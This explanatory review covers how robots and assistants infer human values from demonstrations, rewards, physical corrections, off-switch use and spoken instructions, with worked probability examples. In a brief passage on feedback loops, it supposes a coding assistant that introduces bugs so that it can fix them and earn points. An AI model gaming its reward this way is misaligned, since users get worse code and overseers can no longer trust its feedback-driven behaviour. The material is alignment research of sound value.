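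Behavior can also have explanations other than doing a task or showing it to a learner. A person who paces up and down the kitchen may be thinking, and someone who takes the outside route to X five times in a row may do so out of habit, which would produce that run of choices at least as reliably as teaching does. Each of these experiments separated the explanations by comparing people who had a learner with people who did not. For a robot, the nearest equivalent would be a record of how the same person moves when they do not think anyone is learning from them.

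## A robot that does not know whether it is being taught

Anyone building a robot that learns from people's actions has to decide whether to make it a literal or a pragmatic interpreter. Early work favoured the pragmatic interpreter, on the grounds that people who want a robot's help have a reason to teach it.

### A reward that only one player knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into a game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a prior over it. The best pair of strategies maximises the total reward they can expect,

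$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big]$$

where *s* is the state of the world, *a<sup>H</sup>* and *a<sup>R</sup>* are the two players' actions, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Nobody has to instruct the human to teach or the robot to learn, because both earn more once the robot knows θ.

In one of their examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. If θ is 0.49, a person who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. A literal robot would infer that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their own items are worth only 1.00, but the robot infers that they value both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person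 gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each is better whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A person who ignored the robot would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

So people do better by teaching a robot, even one designed to expect them to ignore it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a literal robot learning to navigate a grid under 500 random reward settings. It learned more from a demonstrator who took its learning into account than from one who did not. They concluded that designers should expect experienced users to teach.

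Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, built a robot that expects this too. Its human model is

$$P(a^H \mid s, b, a^R, \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta)\big)$$

where *b* is the robot's current belief about θ and *Q* is the total reward the pair can expect. This is the Boltzmann model with *b* added, so the person considers what an action will lead the robot to believe and do. *Q* in turn depends on how the robot will interpret the action, so Fisac and colleagues solve for the person's choices and the robot's interpretation together.

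In their kitchen example, a person wants soup but the robot thinks they want salad. Both recipes need tomatoes and bread, but only the salad needs spinach. When the person waits instead of adding spinach, a pragmatic robot infers that they want soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added it. A literal robot does not correct its belief after the same pause. With four recipes and simulated people at β = 5, the pragmatic robot and its teacher cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a literal robot and a person who ignored its inferences. At β = 1, where people choose much more randomly, the figures were 29% and 24%. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a faster way to solve such games, and found that teaching and pragmatic interpretation helped in larger ones.

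The simulated people behaved exactly as each robot assumed, so these results do not show how a pragmatic robot would perform when watching somebody who is not teaching. Even two partners who want to cooperate may fail to agree on what a signal means. Fisac and colleagues point out that pressing a blue button could consistently mean "fetch the blue object" or, if both players expect it, "fetch the red one".

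### Grass or pavement

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which wrong assumption costs more. In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass, and it watches a person choose a route. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes either route equally often. If it is not, they always take the pavement. Starting from even odds, a literal interpreter that sees the person take the pavement concludes

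$$P(\text{allowed} \mid \text{pavement}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac{1}{3}$$

A teacher would prefer the grass if it is allowed, because only that route shows that it is. Suppose the teacher chooses each route in proportion to the probability a literal interpreter would then give to the truth. Walking on the grass would raise the probability that grass is allowed to 1, and taking the pavement would leave it at 1/3, so the teacher takes the grass three times in four. A pragmatic interpreter that expects this and sees the person take the pavement gives a probability of 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2 to grass being allowed. If it expects a teacher who always takes the grass when it is allowed, it gives a probability of 0. Under Bayes' rule, that probability then stays at 0 even if the person walks on the grass the next day.

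Write *H*<sub>0</sub> for the literal person, *H*<sub>1</sub> for the teacher, *R*<sub>0</sub> for the literal interpreter and *R*<sub>1</sub> for the pragmatic one, and let *U*(*R*, *H*) be the payoff that robot *R* and person *H* share. Milli and Dragan prove that

$$U(R_1,H_1) \ge U(R_0,H_1) \ge U(R_0,H_0) \ge U(R_1,H_0)$$

The proof has three steps. First, *R*<sub>1</sub> is the best response to a teacher, so no other robot does better with a teacher. Second, a teacher does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person would, because otherwise they would not be teaching. Third, *R*<sub>0</sub> is the best response to a literal person, so no other robot does better with that person.

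The result holds for any game in which both players receive the same payoff. It assumes that each robot responds optimally to the person it expects, that people's efforts to teach do not make a literal robot do worse, and that real people match one of the two models. The pragmatic robot with a literal person can never do better than the literal robot with a teacher, but it may do equally well, because the inequalities are not strict.

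The ranking does not settle which robot to build, because it compares pairs in which both the robot and the person differ, and a designer can choose only the robot. It puts a literal robot with a teacher above a pragmatic robot with a literal person, but part of that gap arises because teachers are more informative. The grass example shows the difference if the payoff depends on squared error, which is the square of the gap between the robot's probability that grass is allowed and the truth (1 if it is allowed, 0 if not). The third robot averages the two human models with equal weights.

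| Interpreter | Belief that grass is allowed, after pavement | Average error with a teacher | Average error with a literal person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.33 | 0.111 | 0.167 |
| Pragmatic | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.180 |
| Equal mixture | 0.27 | 0.103 | 0.169 |

The four errors for the literal and pragmatic robots follow Milli and Dragan's ranking. But the pragmatic robot's error is 0.011 lower than the literal robot's with a teacher and 0.013 higher with a literal person, so it is the better choice when the probability that the person is teaching is above about 0.55. The mixture's error is within about 0.003 of the best robot's for either kind of person, so in theory a robot that does not know whether it is being taught can allow for both possibilities with very little extra error.

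### Recordings of real teachers

Milli and Dragan then tried both interpreters on recordings of people doing or teaching the coloured-tile task. They took their model of a teacher from Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*. In this model, the person receives the ordinary reward for each step plus a bonus for convincing a literal observer:

$$r'_t = r_t + \kappa\,\big[b_{t+1}(r) - b_t(r)\big]$$

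Here *b<sub>t</sub>(r)* is the observer's belief in the true reward function *r* before step *t*, and κ is how much the person cares about teaching. This is a form of the belief-directed planning described earlier. It too fitted the teaching group reliably better than ordinary planning did for seven of the eight reward functions.

Each robot guessed which of the eight reward functions was the true one. With simulated teachers, the pragmatic robot guessed better than the literal one, as it should in theory. With real people, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse when they were only doing the task than the literal robot did when they were teaching, as predicted. But the pragmatic robot showed no advantage with real teachers, the people it was designed for. The literal robot did slightly better with them, though the difference was not statistically significant.

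Milli and Dragan suspected that some of the people asked to teach were not teaching. The literal model fit better for 89.7% of the people who were only doing the task, but the teaching model fit better for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When the researchers simulated a group in which only 70% taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed.

They also simulated people who switched between the two models from step to step, following the teaching model with probability α. When every simulated person had an α of 0.5, the value that best fit the group as a whole, the pragmatic robot was right 97% of the time. When each had the α estimated for a real participant, it was right 90% of the time. The literal robot was again unaffected.

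Individual variation is only part of the explanation, because a pragmatic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the teaching model in ways nobody has identified. One possible cause is the model's settings, which they took from the 2018 study. Ho and colleagues chose these settings to make simulated paths look like people's. Their simulated person doing the task was very reliable, with a temperature of 0.08, but their simulated teacher planned for an observer who expected a much more erratic person, with a temperature of 3.0. Settings that produce realistic paths may not be right for inferring values from real ones.

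Human learners did benefit slightly from knowing that a coloured-tile demonstration was meant to teach, which suggests that the pragmatic robot's problem was its particular model of human behaviour. In the 2018 study, knowing this also raised the learners' confidence by about 3.6 points on a 100-point scale. The evidence against the pragmatic robot comes from one small grid game with about 60 demonstrators.

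### Better predictions and worse inferences

Milli and Dragan found that the pragmatic robot's inferences did not improve when they gave it the model in which people switch between doing and teaching, even though that model fitted the teachers far better than either pure model. Even an α of 0.01 or 0.99 gave a much better fit than 0 or 1, probably because each pure model gives almost no probability to some moves that people make, and a single such move makes the whole path very improbable under that model. Mixing in a little of the other model prevents this, but it may add little information about which tiles are safe.

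They illustrate the general problem with nine observations of people who have one of two objectives, A or B, and can take one of three actions.

| Objective and action | Times observed | Probability in first model | Probability in second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, action 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| A, action 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B, action 2 | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B, action 3 | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Predictive likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to all the observed actions, given the objectives. It is (2/3)<sup>6</sup>(1/3)<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.0033, for the first model and (2/3)<sup>4</sup>(1/3)<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.0008, for the second. The first model's likelihood is four times as high, so it predicts the behaviour better.

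Inferential likelihood is the probability a model gives to all the true objectives after it sees the actions and applies Bayes' rule, here with even prior odds. Under both models, actions 1 and 3 reveal the objective with certainty, so only the three cases of action 2 matter. The first model gives each objective a probability of 1/2 in these cases, for a product of (1/2)<sup>3</sup> = 0.125. The second gives 1/3 to A and 2/3 to B, for a product of (1/3)(2/3)<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.148, so it infers objectives better even though it predicts actions worse. The paper prints the exponent in the second product as 3 instead of 2, which would give about 0.099 and contradict its own claim.

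The example is peculiar because the first model matches the observed frequencies exactly but still infers worse. This occurs only because the prior treats A and B as equally likely, although B is twice as common in the data, and the second model's error happens to offset this mismatch. With a prior of 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B, the first model would score 0.148 and the second 0.128.

The broader claim still holds, because inference depends only on how the probability of an action differs between objectives. A human model could be very bad at predicting which foot people step off with and still infer just as accurately whether grass is allowed. Another model could predict the foot perfectly but infer worse because it overestimates how often people signal.

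Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in a much larger experiment. In *AssistanceZero*, they trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible structures they had in mind. They built eight human models and trained an assistant with each. The model that best predicted people's next actions only imitated recorded players. Left to build alone, it finished 41% of a house in ten minutes, while people finished 80%. Combining imitation with planning made the predictions slightly worse but raised the share finished to 75%, and models of this kind produced the best assistants overall. The likely cause is that small errors pile up over a long task, which is not Milli and Dragan's explanation. But in both cases, choosing the human model by how well it predicted individual actions would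 have been a mistake.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the eight assistants using simulated people, then tested only their chosen assistant with real players. The players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The chosen assistant used a human model trained on recordings of five people, both alone and with a helper. Any signals those people gave were already in the recordings, so the researchers did not have to decide in advance whether the people were doing the task or signalling.

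### How much error a robot can tolerate

No human model will be exactly right, so designers need to know how quickly inferences get worse as the model does. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that small errors of the worst possible kind in the human model can make the inferred reward function arbitrarily wrong. They also show that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states exactly which errors several popular human models tolerate, and concludes that designers can never realistically eliminate misspecification, except perhaps in very narrow settings.

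How people fall short of optimal choice may matter less than whether the robot knows about it. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming that a person was Boltzmann-rational did far more harm than the irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a nearby reward because they do not see a better one farther away. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality then infers that the distant reward is not much better.

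*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines a robot's mistakes about what the person could have done. Some do little harm, while the worst lead the robot to infer the opposite of what the person wants. These mistakes are especially dangerous for a pragmatic interpreter, because it learns so much from the options people pass up. For example, someone in a wheelchair may keep to the pavement whether or not grass is allowed, so the robot's belief that grass is allowed should stay at 0.5. If the robot wrongly assumes the person could have crossed the grass, a literal interpreter lowers that belief to 1/3, and a pragmatic one lowers it to 0.2 or even 0.

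### When a person cannot correct the robot

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) reply to Milli and Dragan that people's control over the outcome matters as well as accuracy. They argue that a pragmatic robot gives people more of this control, even if its model of the human is wrong.

In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will add one more each, with the person going first. The finished shape may be broad, which takes two more blocks at the side, or tall, which takes one at the side and one on top. A person who wants the broad shape must place their block at the side. A person who wants the tall one can start with either block. If *b* is a literal robot's prior belief in the broad shape, then after seeing a block at the side its belief can rise no higher than

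$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

however rational it assumes the person to be. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an inference ceiling. It is also the source of the 1/3 in the grass example, where a prior of 0.5 that grass is off limits can rise only to 2/3 after one walk on the pavement.

If *b* is below 1/3, the ceiling is below 1/2, and the robot builds the tall shape whatever the person does, even if the person wants the broad one. The robot puts a block on top if the person places one at the side, and at the side if the person places one on top.

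A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would have put their block on top, since even a literal robot would infer the tall shape from that. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean the broad shape, whatever its prior. The person loses nothing by signaling, because each placement is useful for the shape it indicates.

The example is consistent with Milli and Dragan's ranking. Suppose that 20% of people want the broad shape and the robot knows this. The literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it is right 80% of the time whether or not people signal. The pragmatic robot is always right with people who signal, but it is right only 60% of the time with people who don't, because half of those who want the tall shape start at the side. The pragmatic robot is therefore more accurate on average if more than half of people signal. Its advantage is clearer on control,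 because anyone who learns how it interprets their first block can get the shape they want.

The result relies on people being extremely sensitive to small differences. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac assume a perfectly rational person who plans for a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes. If that imagined robot rarely errs, the person's first block hardly affects what it will build, so the person has little reason to prefer one signal to the other. With *b* at 0.2 and the imagined robot's β at 10, the right signal is better by only about 0.0025 points, while a correctly placed block is worth one point. All the tests were simulated, so they do not show whether people would find or follow the convention.

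We cannot answer that from Milli and Dragan's data either. Their teachers demonstrated for another person and never saw a learner respond, so they had no chance to notice a misreading and change their behaviour. Milli and Dragan suggest that simpler robots may be better if people find them easier to teach. That is plausible where the person can give several demonstrations, but in the block example a literal robot would build the wrong shape even for someone who understood the robot perfectly.

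## Praise, punishment and corrections as messages

People also teach by reacting to what a learner does. A dog owner hands out biscuits, a parent scolds, and somebody sitting beside a robot arm pushes it away from their laptop. A reaction like this can work both as an incentive, because the learner may like or dislike it, and as a comment on what the learner has just done. A learner who treats it as an incentive should sometimes behave very differently from one who treats it as a comment.

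### A dog that never goes home

Suppose a dog is standing on a garden path, one step from the door of the house. Its owner wants it to stay on the path and go in. She gives it +1 for going in, which ends the lesson. She also gives it +1 for stepping from the flowerbed back onto the path, and −0.5 for stepping off it.

A learner that only wants to maximise this feedback can go in and collect 1. Or it can step off the path and back on for ever, gaining 0.5 each time round. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, circling is worth

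$$\frac{-0.5+\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

At γ = 0.9 this is about 2.1, so the dog stays in the garden. It prefers circling whenever γ is above about 0.82. A time limit would not fix the problem. With nine steps left and no discounting, the dog does best by circling four times and then going in, which earns 3 instead of 1.

A learner that treats the feedback as comment has no reason to circle. It asks which behaviour the owner is trying to teach. Write π\* for that behaviour, and *f<sub>i</sub>* for her feedback on action *a<sub>i</sub>* in situation *s<sub>i</sub>*. Then

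$$P(\pi^* \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\pi^*)\prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

After one −0.5 and one +1, this learner has good evidence that leaving the path was wrong and returning was right, so it would learn very little from further trips round the flowerbed.

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) used loops of this kind to find out which sort of learner people have in mind. Someone designing incentives should avoid loops, or remove them once a learner starts exploiting them, but someone commenting on each move may easily create them.

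In the first experiment, 39 people trained virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. A path ran up the left side and along the top to a house, and the other four tiles were garden. Each participant watched 24 different dogs make a single move and responded to each on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). The researchers also asked which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would like on balance, so they did not have to assume, for example, that two praises outweigh two scoldings. Thirty-six of the 39 participants rewarded at least one loop, a series of moves that ends where it began. The longest, a six-step circuit along the path and back through the garden, would have earned a dog 1.20 on average.

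People may have been treating biscuits as incentives and praise as commentary. A second version, with 80 people, let half of them give only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and the other half only words. Thirty-six of the 40 people in the physical-feedback group rewarded a loop, as did 35 of the 40 in the words-only group.

Another possibility is that people reward small steps to get a beginner started, and stop once it has learned. Ho and colleagues tested this with a single dog programmed to improve regardless of what its trainer did. People did cut back their rewards, but slowly. After two perfect days, the six-step circuit still earned the dog 0.67. After seven, it earned 0.19, which was not reliably above zero, although people were still rewarding the individual correct steps.

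In the last three experiments, with 180 people each, the learners actually learned from the feedback. Four of the six algorithms maximised it and two interpreted it. People could teach the interpreting algorithms the whole task. They taught the maximising ones to stay on the path, but often could not get them to go into the house. A simulated trainer that rewarded only arrival and punished mistakes succeeded with all six, so the task itself was not the obstacle. People did not cut their rewards more when a dog was exploiting them. The better an algorithm was at maximising reward, the harder people found it to train. The results were similar when the learner was a four-year-old boy walking to the bathroom without treading on a white carpet.

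These experiments show that people's feedback makes a poor incentive scheme. They are weaker evidence that people mean to communicate, because a person could create loops just by designing incentives badly. Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning often make this mistake. In the first experiment, only 15 of the 39 participants clearly followed the predicted pattern of rewarding right moves and punishing wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto a path tile, even one in the wrong direction. A robot that maximised the feedback would go wrong with either group, but a robot that interpreted it would also need to identify which kind of trainer it had.

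People who are punished seem to look for a message in the punishment too. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to be as effective as a harmful one.

### Silence and expectations

A lack of feedback may also be a message. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed learning algorithms that take account of the trainer's strategy, because some trainers use silence as a signal. Suppose one trainer praises 80% of right moves and never scolds, while another scolds 80% of wrong moves and never praises. If a move was equally likely to be right or wrong, silence from the first trainer lowers the probability that it was right to 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17, while silence from the second raises that probability to 1/1.2, or about 0.83. A learner that records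 silence as zero reward would miss this information in both cases.

What the trainer expected matters too. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations. They therefore treat praise as a choice between two paths, the one the robot took (ξ<sub>R</sub>) and the one the person expected (ξ<sub>E</sub>):

$$P(\text{praise} \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_R))}{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_R)) + \exp(\beta\, r(\xi_E))}$$

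An owner may give a puppy a biscuit for getting halfway home, then give it nothing for the same behavior two weeks later, while valuing the walk just as much as before. This could be why people gave smaller rewards as the programmed dog improved. A system that treated each reward as a measurement of value would wrongly conclude that walking home had become less valuable.

### Feedback in words

A dog given a biscuit has to work out which part of its behaviour the owner liked, but a teacher using language can name that part. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) studied how people give feedback in words. They put 208 people into 104 pairs of one teacher and one learner. In each of ten rounds, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points each. Only the teacher could see what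 the shapes were worth, and after each round the teacher could write whatever they liked in a chat window.

The researchers distinguished three forms of feedback. Evaluative feedback, such as "good job", judges what the learner did. Descriptive feedback, such as "I think yellow is bad", concerns features of the world. Imperative feedback, such as "top left would have been better", names an action the learner should have taken. According to their automatic classifier, 63% of rounds contained evaluative feedback, 34% descriptive and 6% imperative, and some rounds contained more than one form. Teachers tended to give descriptive feedback at first and moved to praise and criticism as their learners improved.

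Sumers and colleagues then built artificial learners. The literal one measures how positive a message is, written ζ, and works out which features it is about, written **f**. It looks for values *w* that would explain the tone:

$$\zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{f}^{\top} w,\ \sigma^2)$$

After "good job", **f** covers everything the learner has just collected, so all those shapes share the credit, but after "yellow is bad" it covers only yellow.

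This learner has trouble with a teacher who just writes "pink circles". Because the words have no positive or negative tone, it values pink circles at about zero. A second, "pragmatic" learner adds two rules inspired by Grice's maxims. It treats a neutral mention as favourable, since the teacher presumably had a reason to mention pink circles. It also lowers its estimate of everything the teacher did not mention, on the assumption that teachers mention what matters.

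With new human teachers, the pragmatic learner achieved 42.8% of the best possible score on average, compared with 34.7% for the literal learner and 35.0% for a neural network trained on the earlier conversations. Human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores, had achieved 44.3%. When the artificial learners received only descriptive messages from the earlier games, the pragmatic one scored 58.2% and the literal one 40.6%.

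However, the two rules are shortcuts. Unlike the rational speech act model, they do not model a teacher choosing between messages, and the researchers tuned the rules' strength to this game. Lowering the estimated value of whatever a teacher leaves out makes sense when the teacher is pointing to the valuable shapes. But a household robot that did the same after hearing "the kitchen looks great" might wrongly conclude that the bathroom doesn't matter to anyone.

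### Choosing which kind of feedback to give

A robot in a home would receive many kinds of feedback, often about the same mistake. Jeon and colleagues treat each kind as a Boltzmann choice from its own set of options, in a general account they call reward-rational choice.

| What the person does | What else they could have done | What the robot compares |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two paths | Picked the other | The two paths |
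| Pushes the robot's arm | Pushed it differently | The path that would follow from each push |
| Switches the robot off | Left it on | Stopping here and carrying on |
| Punishes the robot | Praised it | The path the person expected and the path it took |

A robot that learned only from the row in front of it would still miss something. A person who pushes the arm could have switched the robot off, and somebody who switches it off could have pushed it. Jeon and colleagues call this choice between kinds of feedback the meta-choice, and they model it with a second Boltzmann formula:

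$$P(\mathcal{C}_i \mid r) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta_0\,\mathbb{E}[r \mid \mathcal{C}_i]\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\beta_0\,\mathbb{E}[r \mid \mathcal{C}_j]\big)}$$

Here 𝒞<sub>i</sub> is a kind of feedback, the expectation is the reward the person can expect from using it, and β<sub>0</sub> measures how reliably they pick the best kind.

Suppose a robot is carrying coffee to a guest, and every route crosses a white rug. Its owner nudges it towards the shortest crossing. If the robot considers only the nudge, it learns that she wants it to cross less of the rug, but not whether the delivery is worth the risk. But she could have switched it off. Say finishing the delivery is worth 1 to her if she cares more about the coffee and −1 if she cares more about the rug, while switching the robot off is worth 0 either way. With β<sub>0</sub> = 1, she corrects the robot rather than switching it off with probability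 0.73 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. If the robot starts from even odds, its belief that she cares more about the coffee should rise to 0.73.

Jeon and colleagues tested the idea on a grid with a goal and some lava, where a simulated person could either correct the robot or switch it off. When every possible correction led through lava, the person switched the robot off, and the robot became more confident that lava was bad. When a correction was the better option, the person didn't use the off switch, and the robot could infer that reaching the goal was important. Robots that took account of this choice made better decisions in new environments.

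All the people in these tests were simulated, and the gains depended on their choosing sensibly. The robot did much worse when they picked a kind of feedback at random but it assumed they had a reason. Real people also consider convenience, which the basic formula leaves out. If the off switch is across the room and walking there counts as a loss of 3 for the coffee drinker, she will nearly always push, whatever she cares about, so a push should raise the robot's belief only to about 0.53.

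### Which part of a push is meant

A push is harder to interpret than a switch because it changes several things at once. Robot arms have usually treated pushes as disturbances, giving way and then returning to their planned path. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues argue that people often push a robot because it is doing the task wrong, so the robot should change its plan for the rest of the task.

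Their robot scores a path by features such as the cup's height above the table or its distance from a person. It knows the features but not how much weight the person gives to each. When somebody pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned path ξ<sub>R</sub> smoothly in the direction of the push, and takes the result, ξ<sub>H</sub>, as the path the person wanted. With Φ for the total of each feature along a path and α for how fast the robot learns, it updates its estimated weights by

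$$\hat\theta \leftarrow \hat\theta + \alpha\,\big[\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big]$$

Ten people tried this with a real robot arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or took it over a laptop. They spent less time and effort correcting the arm when it learned from their pushes than when it gave way and then went back to its plan. But the researchers had shown participants the correct behaviour and told them to correct the robot, so it could safely assume that their pushes were meaningful. In a kitchen, someone might bump into it by accident. If a bump is equally likely whatever the person wants, the robot should learn nothing from it about what they want.

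Even a deliberate push may change things the person didn't mean to change. Someone who pushes the cup down towards the table will probably also move it towards their own body. If the push raises closeness to the table by 0.5 and closeness to the person by 0.2, the formula increases both weights, and the robot starts moving closer to the person on its own. Losey and colleagues therefore tried a rule that assumes the person means to change only one feature at a time, so the robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, here closeness to the table.

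They compared the two rules on a simulated person who tended to pull the cup towards themselves by mistake. This person had to correct the robot during 5.24 time steps on average under the first rule and 3.56 under the second. With a simulated person who pushed accurately, the rules did equally well. The second rule can still fail if the accidental change is larger than the intended one, since the robot then learns only from the accidental change. If somebody means to change two things with one push, the second rule ignores one of them, at least until the next push.

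Later corrections can help explain earlier ones. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) points out that earlier methods compare each correction with the robot's previous behaviour without considering how the corrections are connected. For example, a person might pull a cup down and slightly too close, then push it away again. The second correction alone suggests that the person wants more distance, but the two together suggest that they only wanted the cup lower.

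All of this assumes that the robot's model includes every relevant feature. If someone pushes the arm away from a houseplant and the robot has no feature for plants, it will attribute the push to whatever else changed, perhaps the height of the cup. One remedy is to estimate β for each push. If the person pushed much harder than the change in the known features required, they were either careless or concerned about something the robot cannot represent. Either way, the robot should learn less from the push. Andreea Bobu and colleagues have used this approach with robot arms.

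Suppose the push improves the path by 0.2 if height matters and makes no difference if it does not. With β added to Losey and colleagues' approximate formula, the push multiplies the odds that height matters by exp(0.2β). If the odds start even, the robot's belief that height matters rises to 0.88 when β is 10, but only to 0.55 when β is 1. The lower β keeps the robot from learning something false about height, but somebody still has to point out the plant for the robot to learn about it.

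### Ratings of a chatbot

Developers commonly train language models on comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two replies. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, give the usual formula for learning from these choices, the Boltzmann model with two options. If a rater picks the reply they think is worse, the model treats this as noise. For scores from 1 to 10, Metz and colleagues train the system to reproduce the score. Neither of these standard methods models what the rater is trying to teach.

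That may do little harm when someone compares two finished replies. The rater can see both options, and Ho and colleagues point out that incentives and comments lead to the same behaviour when the learner has only one choice to make. Longer tasks are riskier. If a user gives a coding assistant +1 for each bug it fixes and −0.5 for each bug it introduces, the assistant can gain points as the dog did, by introducing bugs in order to fix them. A single score for the finished program would remove that particular loop.

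Combining several kinds of feedback might make up for the weaknesses of each. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, the robot learned most from demonstrations at first, and comparisons became more useful once it needed fine-tuning. Metz and colleagues tested ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and comparisons between descriptions in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. The two descriptive kinds generally gave the best results, although demonstrations worked best in one swimming task.

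But a program generated all of this feedback from the true reward. For instance, it rated stretches of behaviour by sorting them into ten bands according to the reward they had earned. The researchers also tested noisy feedback, but random error poorly represents a person who marks down a good answer because they are tired of its style. The study can show how much information each kind of feedback could carry, but not what people mean when they give it, and the researchers call for studies with human participants.

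Ratings in everyday conversations are harder to interpret than paid comparisons, because users can respond in many other ways. Someone who dislikes a reply can click a thumbs-down button, ask again in different words, explain what was wrong, or close the window. This meta-choice is also evidence, since a user who takes the trouble to correct a reply probably thinks it worth fixing, though they may simply need the answer. A missing rating could mean that a user who only ever complains is satisfied, or that one who usually clicks thumbs up is disappointed. A thumbs-down may also reflect high expectations, so the same reply could please a new user and annoy an experienced one.

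None of these experiments used real chatbot conversations, so they don't show how much an assistant would gain from modelling feedback this way. The results with the coloured shapes suggest that follow-up messages would be a good place to start, since descriptions taught the pragmatic learner more than praise and criticism did. A message like "Shorter, please" tells the assistant what the user disliked about the reply, but not whether they will want short replies in future.

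## What an instruction implies beyond its words

"Shorter, please" is easy to follow once but hard to learn from, because the user hasn't said how broadly it applies. People who give instructions in the middle of a task often leave out even more. Suppose a woman puts three plates on a table and asks a household robot, "Could you get the forks and knives?" She doesn't say how many, but a human helper would bring three of each because the plates show that she is laying the table for three.

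### Combining words with movements

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, used this example to test CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search), a program that infers a person's goal from their words and movements together.

CLIPS assumes that a person picks a goal *g*, works out a joint plan π<sub>g</sub> for herself and the robot, and carries out her own part with the usual Boltzmann noise. If she speaks, CLIPS assumes she mentions something in the plan, and it models her words in three steps. It first looks ahead through the plan and keeps only the actions worth mentioning, such as fetching a key. It then picks a few of these at random to form a command. Finally, a language model estimates how likely someone with that command in mind would be to use the words the robot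 heard.

In simplified form, the robot's belief about her goal is

$$P(g \mid a_{1:T}, u) \propto P(g)\; P(u \mid \pi_g)\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid s_t, \pi_g)$$

where *u* is what she said, and *a<sub>t</sub>* is what she did in situation *s<sub>t</sub>*. The robot's own actions don't appear in the product. If they did, a robot that had been standing still might take its own stillness as evidence that she needed no help.

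This speaker is simpler than the one in the rational speech act model, who chooses words by their effect on a listener's beliefs. She just mentions part of her plan. Her words are still informative about her goal, because different goals call for different plans.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested CLIPS in a grid game where a human player wants one of four coloured gems, which are often behind locked doors. Each key opens one door of its own colour and then disappears. The robot can fetch keys and open doors but can't pick up gems. In one problem, the player asks for the red key when there are three red keys on the grid.

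In a hypothetical example of how the inference could work, the player has been walking in a direction consistent with heading for either the yellow or the blue gem, and red doors block the way to the yellow and red gems.

| Gem | Chance of this walk | Chance of these words | Belief from walk alone | Belief from words alone | Belief from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
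| Red | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Blue | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Green | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

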